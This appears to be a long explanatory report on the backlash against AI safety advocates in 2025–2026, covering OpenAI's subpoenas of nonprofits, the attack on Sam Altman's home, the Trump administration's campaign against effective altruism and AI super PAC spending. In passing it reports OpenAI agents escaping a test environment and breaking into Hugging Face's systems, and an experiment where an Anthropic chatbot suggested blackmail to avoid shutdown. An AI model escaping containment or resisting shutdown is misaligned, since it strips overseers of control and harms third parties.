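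OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious of Musk. He had offered $97.4 billion for the company that February, and court filings showed that he had approached Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about financing a takeover, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta made a bid (Fortune, 2026). Musk's foundation had also been the largest listed donor in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI named in its requests.

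The evidence against the groups themselves was much weaker. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and CANI because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk paid him. Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to anyone there.

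Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of these groups, made the most detailed case against Kwon's explanation. Encode was not a party to Musk's lawsuit but had filed a "friend of the court" brief, in which an outsider advises a court on a legal question, as had Delaware's attorney general. Encode's brief included information about its funding. The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed nothing. Page noted that all these groups had publicly criticised Musk, and that their common cause was opposing OpenAI's restructuring.

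Although Page was not neutral, he was right about how broad the requests were, as the text Kwon published shows. It is less certain that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee had covered similar cases for 20 years and could not remember a company behaving like this, but he suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation is harder to accept because Kwon defended the demands as routine.

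Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that OpenAI was "scapegoating Elon" for concerns that a broad coalition shared. OpenAI reversed the usual pattern by treating safety advocates as instruments of a rival rather than accusing them of causing some harm. This spared it from answering their objections to the restructuring.

No court ruled publicly on whether the demands to Encode and The Midas Project were proper. On 29 August 2025 a federal magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer and Meta's role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Calvin said that a magistrate had also criticised OpenAI's wider conduct in gathering evidence. The evidence-gathering stage of the case was over by October. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained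 unanswered, and he offered no proof that Musk had paid for either group's work. The jury that rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 decided only that he had sued too late.

### What the subpoenas cost

Encode, which had three full-time employees, objected to the requests and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI, then worth about $500 billion, never replied. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which he estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He called the episode the most stressful period of his career.

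Insurance brokers also refused to cover The Midas Project, Futurism reported. A group that criticizes rich companies needs insurance in case one sues, so a refusal can limit what it dares to publish long after a subpoena has lapsed. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring. He said this hadn't worked, but might have if he had been "a bit more green".

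The risk to confidential sources may matter more than the legal bills. OpenAI had asked Johnston for what he described as practically a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the request to Calvin covered private messages with former OpenAI employees about a bill to protect whistleblowers. Employees who want to report a problem will be more reluctant to contact a non-profit if the company can later demand their messages, though it is impossible to count how many decide not to.

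OpenAI also drew public criticism from Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He compared the affair with the exit agreements that had restricted departing staff in 2024, a mistake the company corrected once it became public. This time, Kwon defended OpenAI's actions.

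## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the blame placed on "doomers"

Six months after OpenAI's subpoenas became public, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Critics of AI safety advocates had until then mostly accused them of hidden motives, but after the attack some critics, including a senior OpenAI executive, argued that talk of extinction had helped cause an attempted murder.

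### The case against the suspect

The attack, early on 10 April 2026, set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), a sworn statement for the FBI, describes a three-part document that officers found on him. In the first part, the writer advocated further crimes, listed the names and addresses of AI executives, directors and investors, and said he had killed or tried to kill Altman. The second part was about humanity's "impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman.

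Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says the government would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California brought eight charges, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and could face 19 years to life if convicted of them.

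His public defender, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis. She said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and his parents said he had never harmed anyone. At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. He is presumed innocent, and anyone who explains the attack by what he had read is assuming that he carried it out.

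### Other threats and attacks

Five months before the attack, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He was still missing in April.

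In the week before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre in his district, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gun fired near Altman's property, though it was unclear whether they were aiming at him. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at that point. The incidents also probably had different causes. People oppose data centres for many local reasons, so even if the data centre was the motive for the Gibson shooting, we can learn little from it about the effect of extinction warnings.

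### Who blamed the warnings

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", Fortune (2026) reported. He linked the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" that he attributed to "the Doomers", according to the NonZero Newsletter.

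Altman was more conciliatory. Hours after the attack he published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Fortune (2026) reported. He also said he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", having at first brushed aside a *New Yorker* investigation of him published that week. According to Mother Jones (2026), the magazine had interviewed more than 100 people who knew first-hand how he did business, and most called him power-hungry and manipulative. Altman deserves some latitude so soon after an attack on his home, but an article about how a chief executive treats colleagues is ordinary journalism, and the FBI's account of the suspect's document does not mention it.

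Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose newsletter criticises AI alarmism, read the suspect's posts on the chat platform Discord and saw in them a long process of radicalisation shaped by talk of existential risk. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence".

### The suspect's contact with safety groups

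The campaign group PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator started deleting his messages, which the group described as its usual practice after a ban. PauseAI stopped the deletions once it realised that investigators might need the messages.

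That last detail is embarrassing, and PauseAI deserves some credit for disclosing it. The rest of the account is plausible, since anyone could join the server and 34 messages in two years is not many. One message, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners use much the same language before a petition, though it sounds ominous in hindsight.

He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it answered with a firm yes and he stopped posting, several months before the attack. This was a clearer warning sign than anything PauseAI described, but it is still hard to say what volunteers should have done about a stranger who asked a question and left.

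Other safety groups quickly condemned the attack. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), issued the same day, Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". The institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, so it had its own reputation to protect.

PauseAI described the suspect as a "lone individual", which was a little premature. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who might have helped him. They were looking for her because she had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy and no evidence of a link to PauseAI.

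Kirchner is a harder case for campaigners than Moreno-Gama because he was an organiser. He and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI before they co-founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she expelled them because they wanted to commit illegal acts of civil disobedience. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025. Both groups evidently enforced their rules, but Kirchner, whom both had expelled, still allegedly threatened to kill people.

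### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

The accusation is easier to judge as a series of steps:

1. Prominent advocates say that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, perhaps within a few years, and that known companies are building it anyway.
2. Some people believe them.
3. A believer may conclude that killing an executive is justified if it could save billions of lives, especially if lawful protest seems to be failing.
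4. In a large audience, a few believers will be desperate or ill enough to act on that conclusion.
5. Advocates can foresee this, so they share the blame when it happens.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. Besides the document's section on extinction, a Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* found that his posts hardened in tone over time and that he came to call AI development "a race to the grave". It is implausible that ideas about AI risk had nothing to do with the attack.

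The reasoning fails at the third step. Even someone who accepts everything in the book has no good argument for murder, because killing one chief executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a halt, and violence makes such an agreement less likely by discrediting the people who ask for it. A desperate person may not think this through, so advocates who describe the danger as nearly certain have a particular duty to explain why violence would be both wrong and useless.

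Research on political violence partly supports the fourth step. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found in experiments published in 2014 that even mild fighting metaphors increased support for political violence, mainly among people who already had aggressive personalities. But he measured attitudes rather than violent acts, and he did not test predictions of disaster. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko have argued that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, because the great majority of people with extreme views never act on them. Warnings of extinction have been in the news since 2023 and very few people have responded with violence, which rules out a strong general effect but leaves open the possibility that the warnings contributed in one unusual case.

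If the defence is right that he was psychotic, the warnings explain less of the attack. They may still have influenced what he feared and whom he targeted, since people in a psychotic crisis often form delusions around whatever is in the news. The defence has an obvious interest in arguing psychosis, as prosecutors do in arguing that the attack was deliberate and political.

### Incitement, influence and shared belief

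The fifth step treats very different kinds of responsibility as the same. Incitement means urging people to commit a crime, and the Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that American governments may punish such speech only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Nobody has produced a statement by a safety group that comes close to meeting that test, and the defendant is the only person in this case alleged to have urged others to kill. Weiss-Blatt herself said that Elmore was "never advocating violence". The most violent-sounding proposal from a well-known advocate is probably Yudkowsky's, in a 2023 essay for *Time*, that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks an international ban. He was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, and he has rejected violence by individuals, though a careless reader could miss the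 difference.

A fairer complaint is that such influence is foreseeable. A speaker can predict that a frightening claim will occasionally reach a dangerous listener, and after Kirchner's alleged threats nobody in the movement could call the risk imaginary. That does not oblige people to keep quiet about a danger they believe is real. Doctors who warn about a pandemic cannot rule out that a listener will attack a laboratory, but they can be held to account for exaggeration, and so can AI safety advocates. The Inquirer describes a talk in Berkeley by Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk. One of his videos, about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then drew 10 million views. He had found the murder detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but he chose the word because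 it frightened people more.

Weiss-Blatt's own example is weaker. She pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI smarter than itself. The title resembles the suspect's message about midnight, but midnight has been a standard image of catastrophe since atomic scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947.

Sharing a belief with an attacker does not make a person responsible for the attack. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI, so blaming everyone who holds that view would make him partly responsible for the attempt on his own life, which is absurd. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it was easy to conflate groups that want to destroy technology violently with those that want to regulate or pause it. He thought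 it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

### The industry's own warnings

Lehane's complaint also leaves out the AI industry's own part in frightening the public. Gizmodo replied that AI executives had used warnings of destruction as a sales tactic, testified to Congress about how scary AI was, and were now telling everyone else to calm down. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, pointed out that technology executives had spent years saying that AI could help people build bioweapons, cause mass unemployment and perhaps end humanity. A few days before the attack, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

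Executives may also contribute to anti-tech extremism by telling people that nothing can be done. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported in July that describing AI's adoption as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. Lubrano described a similar pattern among the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century. He said they opposed the uncontrolled introduction of machinery rather than technology itself, and turned to violence after nobody listened.

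This theory is no better proved than Lehane's, and it would be just as unfair to blame the attack on an executive who predicted job losses. But the two messages do differ. A campaigner who says that AI is deadly and that a law could stop it gives a frightened person something lawful to do, unlike an executive who says that AI will transform everyone's life whether they like it or not. PauseAI made a similar point when it argued that the alternative to peaceful movements is desperate individuals acting alone. That argument is convenient for PauseAI, and this case only partly supports it, because the suspect had found two peaceful groups and allegedly acted anyway.

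Lehane's accusation comes close to scapegoating. He blamed "the Doomers" as a group rather than criticising particular statements, and he ignored warnings from his own industry, including his chief executive's. The blame was also useful to OpenAI, which was fighting many of the same people over regulation. The Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI, Meta and others had called the AI safety community "doomers" who impede American progress. Weiss-Blatt's criticism is easier to defend because she cited particular people and posts, but she too went further than her evidence when she spoke of "the people fueling AI panic" avoiding responsibility.

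### What campaigners had to deal with

Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She faced questions about the attacker when she landed, and said her group was "being really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made non-violent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

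Both groups stood by their messages. Elmore said that PauseAI US already vetted its volunteers and tightly controlled its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. Stop AI planned to keep protesting at the companies' San Francisco offices, where staff now had good reason to be nervous about strangers.

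## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in autumn 2026

In September 2026, President Trump himself began criticizing AI safety advocates. Within two weeks, he had called the danger of AI a hoax, the Pentagon had denounced effective altruism by name, and a memo describing Dario Amodei as foundational to the movement was circulating in the White House. Officials had previously quarrelled with Anthropic over state laws and weapons, but this time they were reacting to warnings of extinction that had suddenly reached a huge audience.

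### Coxon's resignation

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

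Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked at OpenAI for about three years and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. In a thread on X, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the thread passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million people in two days.

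The Daily Wire, a conservative site, objected that Coxon had spent at most five months at Anthropic and mocked the idea of an entry-level employee as a whistleblower. His short time there is a reasonable ground for questioning how much he knew of Anthropic's plans, but more senior employees supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

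Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the thread's reach. The first is that by September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so people were ready to listen to a warning about AI, as they had not been when Geoffrey Hinton gave his in 2023. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

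Several company heads then called for slower development too, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Amodei, who published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### The "hoax" posts and the Pentagon

Trump responded on Monday 14 September with many posts on his social network, Truth Social. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Over a speakerphone, Trump assured thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

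Trump also made a policy argument, that any slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Forlini adds that the administration worried about the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. A pause that bound only American companies could well let Chinese ones catch up. But by calling the danger a hoax, Trump avoided having to weigh it against this drawback of slowing down.

Early that week a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary responsible for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. Pete Hegseth had already mocked the movement in February when he announced the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, but using it to explain public fear of AI was new. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's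 pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Media outlets friendly to the administration supplied other targets. The *New York Post* investigated the evaluator METR. On the conservative site Twitchy, Brett T. (2026), in *NYPost Looks Into Anthropic CEO's Woke Handpicked AI Watchdog Group*, told readers that METR had ties to effective altruism and "globalists". It is reasonable to ask whether an AI company should have any say in who inspects it, but that has nothing to do with whether the inspector is woke, and it is hard to see how METR's measurements of AI agents could be woke.

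### The memo about Amodei

The following week, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, identified the writer only as a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo was therefore not a statement of government policy, though the adviser had evidently written it with the president in mind.

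The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly tying any of these to Amodei, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" is about Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

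The family and financial ties are real, and effective altruists did pay for much of the early work on AI risk. Most of the list also starts from something some effective altruists believe. Many think a child in Malawi matters as much as one in Ohio, and a few have argued that the suffering of shrimp deserves attention. But counting foreigners equally does not mean putting them above citizens, and the memo's argument works only if readers miss the difference.

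The claim about Amodei is wrong. Two Oxford philosophers founded the movement, and Amodei's role was advising one of its funders. He has said in interviews that he is not a member. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early on, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Anthropic has good commercial reasons to play down the connection, and Askell's remark understates it, given how many of the company's founders and early staff came from those circles. Still, people can leave a movement or never fully join it, and Anthropic's ties to effective altruism do not make Amodei its founder.

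Trump's posts had attacked AI leaders in general. His allies concentrated on Amodei, even though Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also asked for a slowdown. Amodei had written the best-known essay on the subject and was the chief executive most associated with safety, but Curi and Caputo's sources said that he made an easy foil because of his politics as well as his warnings. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

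### Old charges in a new story

Hardly any part of the story was original. Trump and his allies took accusations that different people had made for different reasons since 2022 and ran them together:

- The hoax. Critics on the left had said since 2023 that talk of extinction was advertising for AI companies. Trump kept the idea that the danger was invented but gave the invention a political purpose, which was to sabotage America and his legacy.
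- The cult. Vinod Khosla had complained of the "religion" of OpenAI's directors in 2023. In the memo the movement became a fringe collective out of touch with ordinary Americans.
- The globalists. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with Trump's America First agenda. Effective altruists' donations to poor countries made this easy to say, and so did the prospect that China would gain from a pause.
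- The "psyop", or psychological operation. As Coxon's thread spread, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated campaign connected with the approaching election and with competition from open-source AI. The second half of that is the older charge of regulatory capture.
- The "Doomer Industrial Complex". This is Sacks's name for a well-funded network of organisations that he says pushes for tougher regulation and includes former Biden officials. His colleague Sriram Krishnan had used a similar phrase in October 2025, and the complaint about the Horizon fellows in 2023 had been much the same.

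The accusations are not very consistent. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, a question Sacks had been answering for a year by saying that the regulations would protect Anthropic from competitors. The accusations of a cult and of a hoax also conflict, because cult members who sincerely expect the end of the world are not perpetrating a hoax. Listeners did not have to reconcile the accusations, because every version blamed the same people.

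This episode comes closer to scapegoating than any of the earlier ones. The administration had to explain why so many Americans had turned against AI. Effective altruists were partly responsible, having funded research, fellowships and campaigns about AI risk for a decade. But they did not run the agents that broke into Hugging Face, raise anyone's electricity bill or plan a data centre. Blaming them was also useful, and Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit a broad public anxiety before it became legislation. The references to shrimp and veganism were about who the accused are, since their diet has no effect on whether an AI agent stays inside its test environment.

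Some people who don't support Trump also dislike the movement. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety were false. Someone can hold that view in good faith, but an investor in AI also has a reason to want it to be true.

### Whether the industry organised the backlash

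Each side accused the other of running a covert campaign. Tyler Johnston made the case against the industry on 25 September in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

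Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to a group with overlapping ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He named Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three advocacy groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He concluded that industry insiders and political groups were largely responsible for spreading the story.

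Johnston is not a neutral observer. He founded The Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and he campaigns for tighter control of AI companies. OpenAI's president is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. This doesn't make Johnston's data wrong, but he chose the search terms and categories, and some of those choices are debatable. For example, he counts the argument that liability law is enough as an attack, but it is an ordinary policy position, and including it makes the backlash look bigger than it was.

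The larger problem is that Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the story and then asked who they were. This can identify prominent participants, but not their share of all the criticism. A spike straight after the resignation also doesn't show that anyone gave instructions, since people with the same interests tend to react to news on the same day. Johnston acknowledged that several heavy posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties, and that a few critics came from the left. He also granted that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism like any powerful interest.

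A political adviser wrote a memo of talking points for the president, and the White House reposted the Pentagon's slogan. These are the best evidence of organisation on the administration's side, stronger than the tweets. Whatever part the industry played, somebody in Trump's circle was trying to coordinate a message.

### Whether effective altruists organised the warnings

The opposite case appeared first in the *Washington Examiner* on 17 September, when Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued that organisations warning about AI had backing from allies of Anthropic. This is often a fair description of their funding. Coefficient Giving funds much of the field and has family ties to Anthropic, and readers of these groups' warnings ought to know that. But these ties are much weaker evidence that Anthropic or its allies decided what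 the groups would say. For example, Coefficient Giving also gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, and that has not made OpenAI an ally of Anthropic.

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, went further. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, claimed on 29 October to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown, which exploited the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. The evidence consists largely of connections between people:

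- Two members of Congress introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Both had taken donations from Anthropic, which ranked second among contributors to the Democrat, Ted Lieu, and first among those to the Republican, Jay Obernolte.
- Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave organisational support to the employees' letter.
- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the effective altruists' online forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund.
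- Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, previously worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and gave money to a super PAC that Anthropic's donations indirectly support.

Some of these connections are worth knowing about, especially the donations to legislators who write AI bills, but others are very weak. The Future Fund had closed more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview. Wang calls Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, an effective altruist, but Crawford is much better known for arguing that technology has been good for humanity and that we should have more of it. Lieu had been openly worried about advanced AI since 2023, so he did not need a donation to become interested in it.

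The word "premeditated" also fits poorly with the order of events. Effective altruists did not arrange for OpenAI's agents to escape. Groups with a long-standing policy goal saw an opportunity, organised a letter and openly put their names to their support for it. This was ordinary coordination, and Wang is entitled to report it. But money and connections don't explain the public response to Coxon very well, because the same donors, forums and non-profits existed in February, when Sharma left the same company with much the same warning and reached about a hundredth of the audience.

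Guilt by association can also be used against any side. Sacks wrote for and helped edit the *Stanford Review* as a student, and a reader could cite that as equally weak evidence that Wang's article was part of the White House campaign.

Opponents of AI safety also relied on misleading arithmetic. The *New York Post* used the Bull Moose Project's report on "doomer" money, which put the network's spending so far at $5.9 billion and its pledges at another $37.8 billion. About 86% of the total is therefore unspent. The *Post* also reported $611 million in combined donations to candidates, "dark money groups" and safety organisations, and added that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Readers could easily conclude that Democrats had received nearly all of the $611 million. The technology blog Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive even by the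 *Post*'s standards. The people the *Post* quoted on the ecosystem of "AI doomerism" included Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an advocacy group in the Leading the Future network.

### The super PACs

Much of the money on both sides went into elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for each party. Most of the figures below come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge (2026) reported Amodei's gift in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

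| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25M each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1M) |
| New York's 12th District, June primary | More than $8.1M against Alex Bores | About $15M for Bores |
| Republicans it backed in November's closest races | Most lost | Most lost |

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit in the Public First network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems because, according to Wang, the same non-profit provides most of the funding for Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of the network's super PACs, and when Anthropic's money pays for research, other donors' money can go to advertising.

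At OpenAI, Altman was asking for slower AI development while Brockman was financing Leading the Future, a network that spent millions against a supporter of AI regulation. OpenAI says people should judge its views by what the company itself says and does. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, as saying that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

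Less is known about the other groups Johnston named. He describes Innovation Council Action as an industry-affiliated advocacy group with ties to the *All-In* podcast, and Alliance for the Future as an anti-regulation group that does not disclose its donors. He discusses both as sources of posts rather than as big spenders in particular races.

### The November midterms

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, and about 42% of it was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

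After that, the industry became cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

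Leading the Future did poorly in the elections on 3 November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, the most the industry spent on any competitive race that autumn. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

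Some accounts of the defeat exaggerate the AI industry's part in it. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the day after the vote, calculated that super PACs from the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones, but most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies. A longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), put crypto's spending at $170 million, including $58.6 million on three Republicans who lost. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 seats.

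Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did badly, but most of the Republicans that Public First supported in close races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of their victories to anger over data centres. Voters who object to data centres, however, may never have heard of effective altruism or thought about extinction. The campaign against "doomers" evidently did not make AI popular in time for the election, but it is hard to tell from the results whether it damaged its targets.

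Three days after the vote, Trump wrote that only foolish leaders would say no to what he now called "Super Intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026).

### Republicans who disagreed

Republicans had never been united about AI. In December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called them "the AI party" because of Trump's commitment to the technology, but noted that Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley were sounding alarms about jobs, children and safety. By then, Congress had twice rejected attempts to block state AI laws.

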